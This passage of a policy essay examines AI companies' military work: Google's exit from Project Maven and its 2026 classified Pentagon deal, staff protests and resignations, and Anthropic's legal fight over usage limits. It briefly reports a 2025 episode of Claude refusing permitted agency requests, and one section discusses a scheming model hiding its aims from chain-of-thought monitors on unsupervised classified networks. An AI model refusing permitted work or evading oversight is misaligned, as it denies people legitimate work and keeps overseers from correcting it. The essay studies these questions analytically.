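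Game theorists call this an assurance problem. A conditional pledge can help solve it, because each company promises to refuse only if all the others promise too, and gives nothing up until they do. The SDI pledge had no such condition, so the first signers at Cornell were bound even if no one else signed.

In practice, companies do not decide independently. A scandal might push them all towards refusal, and if all eight always made the same choice, the chance of all refusing would be 0.9. Fear of the government could instead make them all sign.

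Assurance that others will refuse doesn't deter a company that would rather be the only seller. If seven companies refuse, the eighth can charge what it likes, so each company has more reason to sell as more of the others refuse. SDI had a milder form of this problem. If 1,000 of the 3,000 applicants had withdrawn, the success rate for proposals would have risen from 10% to 15%, giving the remaining scientists more reason to apply. Preventing such defections takes a law or a penalty, but rival companies that punish each other for selling to a customer may break antitrust law.

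The physicists did not need everyone to refuse. They wanted to deny SDI their profession's endorsement, and 57% of the best departments was enough. An AI developer that refuses in order to make a point can also succeed without the whole industry, but if it wants to keep a capability out of military hands, it can fail because a single competitor is willing to supply it.

### Two campaigns in 2018

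AI researchers have also tried collective refusal. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president quickly gave that assurance, and the boycott ended within days.

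Fifty people succeeded there because they asked for something specific that KAIST could agree to without losing much, and because a university depends on foreign colleagues. The centre stayed open and continued other military research, and they had no way to inspect its work.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a broader pledge. Its signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and 160 companies and organisations signed, including Google DeepMind, its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Elon Musk.

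It is hard to tell whether the signatories kept the pledge. There is no public proof that DeepMind or Musk's companies have built an autonomous weapon, but Google and xAI have both agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If a military used one of those models to help develop such a weapon, the supplier would arguably be supporting it, perhaps without knowing. The pledge has no inspectors and no agreed test of what counts as support. It also binds only those who signed. DeepMind's signature did not commit its parent company, and neither Anthropic nor xAI existed at the time.

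### From the bomb to AGI

Rotblat joined the bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany turned out to be far behind. A developer that supplies the Pentagon because China might reach AGI first could be making the same mistake, or it could be right. Either way, it would benefit from deciding in advance what evidence about China would change its mind. The scientists at Los Alamos had no such rule, and most of them hardly noticed when their reason for building the bomb no longer applied. Rotblat later wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

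In 1944 the government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the finished bombs, so Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour. A frontier AI developer today owns its model and can refuse to hand it over, which gives it much more power than any physicist had then. Its employees are closer to Rotblat's position, although unlike him they can say why they resigned, as several at Google have. If the state took over AGI development, as some people propose, the companies would lose the power to refuse.

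A bomb also has one use, and people can see when a decision to use it is near, so Szilard could petition the president about a single act. SDI money was identified as such, so a physicist knew exactly what to turn down. A general AI model has no military part that its engineers could decline to build, and the military may use it thousands of times a day without anyone making a decision that looks important. Rotblat moved to medical physics to make sure his work did good, but an AI researcher who moves to medicine may still be improving a model that the Pentagon uses.

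In 1944 the Allies were fighting a total war, and many scientists thought it wrong to leave the bomb project before the war ended. The United States is not now fighting for its survival, so an AI developer has time to argue over terms, go to court and explain itself in public. The SDI scientists also had this freedom and used it well. But most of them were confident that the shield would not work, so they could agree more easily and had little reason to fear that refusing would leave the country defenceless. People who want to refuse military work because AGI is near have to persuade colleagues who also expect the technology to work, and who may therefore want their own side to have it.

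## Google: from leaving Project Maven to classified work

In 2018 Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, after thousands of its employees protested, and in 2026 it agreed to put its models on classified networks despite protests from hundreds of them. Maven continued after Google left, so one can check who took it over and what it became. That makes Google the best available test of premise A2, that another supplier will do the same work about as well and on no stricter terms.

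### A condition of sale

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at the lab, gives some evidence for this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He quotes an interview in which a journalist raised the promise with Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, who didn't dispute it when he answered. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how broad the promise was or whether it expired.

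Google later merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab builds Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google sells widely. A promise about DeepMind's technology is hard to keep now that this technology has become Google's main AI product.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software marked objects such as vehicles and people in the footage so analysts could find them faster. Google supplied image-recognition tools and said they were for non-offensive uses only. But finding a truck faster can help an analyst either keep a strike away from civilians or choose the truck as a target.

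About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the Project Maven contract in 2018 and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signers wanted Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019.

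Google published its AI Principles within days of that decision. It promised not to build weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or technology for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Google had therefore adopted the second of the five policies, which refuses only weapons and intelligence work, though its version still allowed some intelligence work.

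Later in 2018 Google stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles.

### What became of Maven

Palantir had taken over by December 2019, according to press reports, about nine months after Google's contract ended. Other contractors had worked on Maven all along, so any pause in the work was short.

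Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. (The Next Web gives $13 billion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) The Pentagon has since made Maven a core system with several years of funding. It wants another $2.3 billion to expand the programme, according to a summary of unclear authorship on longform.social. The software, which once labelled video, now supports command and targeting, and US forces used it in operations in 2026.

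Maven grew to roughly the size that Google's sales staff had expected, even without Google. In emails that The Intercept published in 2018, they expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. The ceiling on Palantir's contract comes to about $260 million a year. Actual spending may be lower than the ceiling, and Maven might have grown sooner with Google's engineers.

Palantir replaced Google on Maven, so *p* (the chance of a substitute) turned out to be 1 in the replaceability formula. Palantir has built much of its business on military and intelligence customers and has no rule like Google's, so *s* (the substitute's share of the harm) was probably close to 1 and may have been higher. Anyone who left Google hoping to keep AI out of targeting achieved little toward that goal. Substitutes may be harder to find now, because far fewer companies can train a frontier model today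 than could do image recognition in 2018.

The refusal had a more lasting effect on how the Pentagon saw Google. In March 2026, eight years after the petition, some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had left Maven and might leave again, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The refusal may also have made the Pentagon keener on contracts that give suppliers no say, though nobody has shown that it did.

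### The way back

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

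Hassabis gave a fuller explanation in the interview about the 2014 sale, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He also said the principles had not changed, because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks.

Turner replies that this can't be true, since the old text named things that Google would not do. He sees a principle as a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that a ban differs from a promise to weigh each case. Hassabis would have a better argument if he admitted the change and defended it. Someone who thinks AGI is near and that an autocracy might get it first (premise D3) can consistently decide that a rule from 2018 is outdated. But the same reasoning would justify dropping any later limit, since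 the competition is likely to get fiercer as AGI approaches.

Google's remaining steps towards classified work were small. In May 2025, Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had cleared the company's isolated systems for secret work, EconoTimes reports. That December, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. In March 2026, Google added eight ready-made agents, which summarise meetings, build budgets and check proposed actions against defence strategy. Emil Michael told Bloomberg the same month that the Pentagon would start with unclassified work, where most of its users are, and then move to classified and top secret work.

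Google still turned down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had succeeded in an early round. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that mention an internal ethics review. The reviewers could object because they knew what the contest was for. As Turner points out, a customer with a general licence for lawful use never has to tell Google its purpose.

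### What a supplier can't see

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified work for the Pentagon. Over 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as saying they know from working on AI that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", which combines premises R1 and R2. They felt that their closeness to the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

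Their main argument concerns what a supplier can see.

1. An ordinary customer sends requests to Google's computers, where Google can scan them, block some of them and close the account.
2. On a classified network, nobody at Google learns what users ask the model or what they do with its answers.
3. If the Pentagon broke a usage limit, Google would not find out, and so could not object, sue or withdraw.
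4. A limit that Google can't check therefore depends entirely on trusting the Pentagon.

The signers called rejecting classified work "the only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms" (quoted in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). One organiser told AFP that classified workloads are opaque by definition. Another wanted Google to reject them "entirely for now", which leaves room to accept them later if someone finds a way to check them.

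This refusal is narrower than declining all military work, because Google could keep supplying GenAI.mil. In one respect it is broader than a ban on weapons, since it rules out even a secret tool for scheduling repairs, which few of the signers would mind if they could be sure the military used it for nothing else. The argument does not assume bad faith. Suppose Google supplies a model for writing summaries, and a unit under pressure starts using it to rank targets. Google would not hear of it, even though nobody planned this use when the contract began.

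However, a guarantee is a lot to ask for. A company that sells trucks to an army can't see where they go either. A contract limit can do some good even if the supplier can't monitor use, because military lawyers read contracts, congressional committees can hold secret hearings, and officers sometimes refuse orders or leak information, but all of them need a clear rule to point to.

Refusing also guarantees only that Google has no part in the harm. The harm could still happen, since Maven's history suggests that someone else would supply the model. The argument will therefore persuade people who accept premise R4, about complicity, more than people who care only about results.

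Turner signed the letter because he preferred its line to none, but he thought it was the wrong line. He had spent his holidays writing a 25-page alternative. Under his plan, a military could use Google's AI for missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. It could not use the AI to attack people without human control over each engagement, or to profile in bulk people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the targeting rule. If a customer insisted on being allowed any lawful use, Google would ask to read the legal memoranda that declared the intended uses lawful.

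If an auditor with a security clearance can see what Google can't, step 4 no longer follows. So a supplier can't see these things partly because of the network and partly because of the contract. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and thinks Google should then have walked away. The letter's organisers expected the same resistance, because they said Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

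### What the agreement binds

Google signed the deal allowing its AI in classified work at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, a person told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). A company spokesperson said Google had amended its existing contract with the Pentagon. A similar amendment could permit the use of far more capable models.

The Information reported the main terms, which Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises:

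- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Both sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, target selection included, or mass surveillance at home "without appropriate human oversight and control".

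These details come from a single unnamed person, although a Pentagon official confirmed the lawful-use wording to the Washington Examiner.

The last term probably isn't a usage limit, though it sounds like one. A lawyer who wanted to bind the Pentagon would have written that it *shall not* use the system in these ways. "Not intended for" describes the parties' intentions, and "should not" is closer to advice. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who think the clause places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

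The reported wording on human oversight is also loose, because it doesn't define "appropriate". The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Dennis notes in an article for Military.com, so the Pentagon could claim to meet the standard by following its own policy. The phrase about oversight comes at the end of the clause, so it may also apply to surveillance. On that reading, the two sides object to mass surveillance of Americans only when it lacks appropriate human oversight.

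The law doesn't fill the gap. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI systems analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

The duty to adjust filters does seem to bind Google. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though he warned that unpublished passages might undermine that guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge called Google's terms "strictly weaker".

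Google's agreement therefore falls between the fourth and fifth policies. Google supplies its model with safety filters, unlike a supplier that hands over its model without conditions. But if the government can have Google change any filter that blocks a lawful use, the filters protect against malfunction only as long as the government wants them.

### The company's reply

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff the next day in a memo saying that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He didn't confirm that the contract existed or explain how Google would check that the Pentagon kept to it. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company's government work included logistics, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence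 of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson said Google still shared a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Google also called it responsible to provide "API access" to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms". An API lets other software send requests to a model without receiving the model itself, and the supplier can normally see those requests. Turner doubts that Google can see them here, because no commander would send the details of a secret mission to Google's ordinary computers. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the Pentagon's own secure data centre and that the requests never leave it. His guess is consistent with how classified networks work.

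The appeal to industry standards is the replaceability argument in milder words. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google was not asking for anything unusual, but each company that signs makes those terms more standard for the next one.

Google could also have argued that refusing had become dangerous. The Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits, and Google has far more government business to lose. Turner suspects that fear of the administration explains much of what happened, including why well-known researchers outside the company stayed silent when he asked them to speak up.

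People outside Google made the case from defence more forcefully. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis it would be "absolutely irresponsible" to hold back while adversaries develop AI as fast as they can. He acknowledged that safeguards generally slow progress and that intelligence failures are a real risk. Chell sells drones to armed forces, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument supports premise D2 but has little bearing on Google's terms, since an enforceable ban on using the model for domestic surveillance would not have made the Pentagon weaker against a foreign army.

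### Why the protest failed in 2026

By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the 2018 letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told a reporter that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's position. In 2024 Google fired about 28 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the protesters put the final number at about 50, according to the newsletter HR NEWS.

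Google also had more to lose by refusing military work than when it left Maven, which was a small contract. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone.

Turner expected an ordinary protest to fail because he thought Google would not care if a hundred research engineers left, but would care about a few people it could hardly replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two, and Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures on the brief added to officials' doubts about the company.

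Turner deliberately built his plan around Dean alone. If a group of senior staff all threatened to resign, the company could deliberately worsen the assurance problem by offering a few of them large retention bonuses, so that the others started to doubt each other. But the plan would fail if Dean did not act, and Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave over the deal. Dean did leave in August, to found a start-up, and has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon. Turner withholds private conversations and warns readers that they can't check his account of them.

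The episode also tests premise A3, that a developer or employee who leaves loses influence. Hassabis had once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later told a biographer that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he could do more for safety by earning trust and having a seat at the table. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same crunch while owning shares in the company and having friends among its managers. Hassabis was at the table throughout, and the staff who wanted binding limits did not get them.

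Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders can't see, and the withdrawal from the drone contest is slight evidence that he did. In August 2026 he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### Three resignations

Several people have left Google over its military work, but not all of them were worried about AGI.

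Turner resigned in June. His campaign began in January, after federal immigration agents shot two people dead and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. He then turned to the Pentagon deal, and most of his essay is about autonomous weapons, surveillance and broken promises. He also thinks AI may be catastrophic, but he addresses that danger only in an appendix. EconoTimes has reported that he puts the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three.

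The appendix extends the letter's argument about the customer to the model itself. Developers now look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Those notes might reveal hidden aims that the model's answers conceal. Someone trained has to read them, but by default a secret military data centre would have no such person and would send nothing back to Google. A scheming model would then be least supervised where it had the best access to commanders and weapons.

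This is the strongest link between the Google case and the belief that AGI is near, because the danger grows as models become more capable. But it is not a decisive reason to refuse, because the Pentagon could train its own monitors, as Turner hopes it will, without Google needing to see any classified information. A developer that shared his worry could make such monitoring a condition of supplying its models.

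Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, wrote in April that he was "speechless" at the deal and called it shameful, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. He resigned in October. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that he considers current models "not robust enough" for military use. He also told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for safely developing a future superintelligence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. For Kirsch the two complaints are connected, because he has little reason to trust a company with a far more powerful model if it can't control how one customer uses today's.

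Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that she told The Intercept the company's technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She objects to what armies do now, and named the American and Israeli militaries. When an interviewer compared her with people who leave AI companies because they fear rogue AI, she said the danger is "a specific human choice" to deploy these systems without limits. She thinks talk of rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility.

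Liguori accuses Google of complicity in genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and Google denies that its technology harms civilians. The evidence about Project Nimbus is incomplete. In 2024 TIME saw a draft contract under which Google billed Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting, but TIME found no evidence that the military used Google's cloud for targeting. According to HR NEWS, Liguori says she knows that the military has used Gemini in war but has no full list of the uses.

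She also worries about more capable systems, but as tools that people use. In April she compared supplying AI agents to the Pentagon with giving away a powerful tool and all control over its use. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, also resigned over the Pentagon deal and wrote to colleagues that management had lost its "moral compass".

Liguori would presumably still have resigned if AGI were fifty years away. Turner says the agreement made it impossible for him to keep working, and it would have had the same gaps. So a company can't answer its critics just by disputing their forecasts. Someone who expects AGI soon has the same objections, and more reason to worry about a permission that may last until AGI arrives. An unnamed DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that today's models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but that these contracts set a precedent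 for later systems and their terms will be hard to tighten afterwards.

### A union at DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted supported the bid. Google replied that employees in general had not voted, and that it valued constructive dialogue with them.

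The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promises it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would have been very useful to an engineer on Maven, who knew what the project was for, but it would help less now that the Pentagon uses the same Gemini as everyone else. This may be why the campaign has also planned research strikes, in which employees would stop working on Gemini.

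A union can solve part of the assurance problem because its members agree in advance to act together, but it would bind only the staff in one country. Liguori, who helped organise the campaign, concluded that petitions had not been enough and the staff should have gone on strike.

### How typical are the objectors?

Petitions and resignations show that some people feel strongly, but not how many do. In May 2024 nearly 200 people, about 5% of DeepMind, signed a letter against military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. The thousand signatures in 2026 equal less than 1% of Google's workforce. Both figures may understate the opposition, because some employees feared retaliation and others hadn't heard about the deal.

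Surveys avoid some of this problem. In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. About three-quarters felt positive or neutral about such work, and about a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. Those who saw advantages mentioned interesting problems and unusual resources, while those with doubts worried about how the Pentagon would use their work.

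In a larger academic survey from 2019, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences said whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on particular military uses of AI. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the first request that a developer license a general model for every lawful purpose. Events since then could have moved opinion either way. The 2020 sample was also small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

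Liguori describes something similar inside DeepMind today. She told The Intercept that her colleagues broadly agree on limits for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagree much more about military work in general, and that many think the West has to defend itself against Russia and China. If that is right, many DeepMind researchers would not want the company to refuse all military work, but most would want enforceable limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which Google's agreement lacks.

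## Anthropic: two limits and the Pentagon's response

Many of Google's protesters wanted their company to set limits that would bind the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts had two such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 it refused to drop them. The Pentagon then stopped buying from Anthropic and declared it a supply chain risk. The dispute is the hardest test so far of the third policy, which is to accept military work with usage limits.

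### Before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to give agencies access to Claude through systems the government had already approved. In March 2025 the agencies started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

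Claude Gov had looser rules than the public version of Claude. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

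Premise R3, that a developer can't see or stop misuse on a classified network, was therefore true of Anthropic from the start. Anthropic trusted the Pentagon to respect the limits and had no way to check whether it did. The Pentagon trusted Anthropic to supply a model without hidden faults, but it could check, because it and its cloud suppliers tested each new version of Claude before anyone used it for real work.

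For about two years this caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026. Government lawyers later cited an episode in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards. Lin saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

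### The demand

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up all but two of the limits. From 4 December until 4 March, its chief executive Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

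The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy memo. In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put any-lawful-use language in every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, since an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged every other supplier to ask for one.

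One practical argument for the policy is that a commander who uses models from several companies can't consult several lists of forbidden uses in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

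Amodei presented these limits as advice about a product. In January he wrote to Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### Different reasons for the two limits

Amodei opposes mass domestic surveillance partly because the law lets agencies buy Americans' personal data without a warrant, a gap that also troubled critics of Google's contract. In his public statement of 26 February, he warned that AI could assemble scattered records of movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up, so a contract that allows every lawful use would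 allow it.

He supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but the statement doesn't address whether Anthropic thinks mass surveillance of non-Americans is fine. A reader asked about this when the statement was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the theologians' argument from dignity raises the same question.

His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models aren't reliable enough. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

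The belief that AGI is near affects the two limits differently. If models improve as fast as Amodei expects, they may soon be reliable enough to select targets, which would remove his main reason for the weapons limit. The surveillance limit becomes more important as models improve, because a better model can learn more from the same records.

However, a leader would need reliable autonomous weapons to carry out the coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Amodei comes close to raising this worry when he says autonomous weapons without proper oversight can't exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day. A developer that shares this worry shouldn't lift the weapons limit just because the weapons have passed a reliability test.

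### From deadline to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He then threatened that if Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

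The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 26 February Amodei published his statement, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.
- At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
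- On 2 March, the next working day, Michael signed a four-page memo that gave the government's reasons. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.
- On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

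Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He had been negotiating with Anthropic himself. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive computer systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, but a supplier has to challenge its use in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) contests only the action under the 2018 act.

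The courts initially disagreed about whether to suspend the government's measures while the cases continued. Lin suspended them on 26 March, saying that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude it "could just stop using" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision a disgrace and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

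In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

1. Anthropic took part in a public debate about the limits of military AI, and the Constitution protects such speech even when it concerns a contract.
2. The penalties would frighten an ordinary speaker into silence.
3. Trump, Hegseth and Michael all tied the penalties to Anthropic's attitude, ideology or statements to the press.
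4. The government couldn't show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. The limits had been in its contracts for two years without anyone calling them a threat.

Lin also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before punishing it. She concluded that the 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work.

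By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so Anthropic differed from other developers only in that the government distrusted it.

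On 25 September, the appeals court accepted the argument about future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process.

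The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The 2010 law refers to an adversary, but the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American company with strong opinions fits the second definition more easily. The 2018 act also lets an agency delay notice in urgent national security cases, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

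The judges also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military suppliers. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban. Measures this broad are hard to explain as a precaution about software. The appeals court reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

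Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition, but that must be a mistake, since it contradicts both her words and her vote.

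Henderson's point matters to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. A customer can't easily tell whether a developer trained a refusal for safety or to impose its politics. Unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the ruling, a developer that is open about its limits gives the government a reason to suspect it of tampering, so it is safer saying nothing in public.

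### The case for the elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. This is a blunt version of premise D5, which more careful people have also defended.

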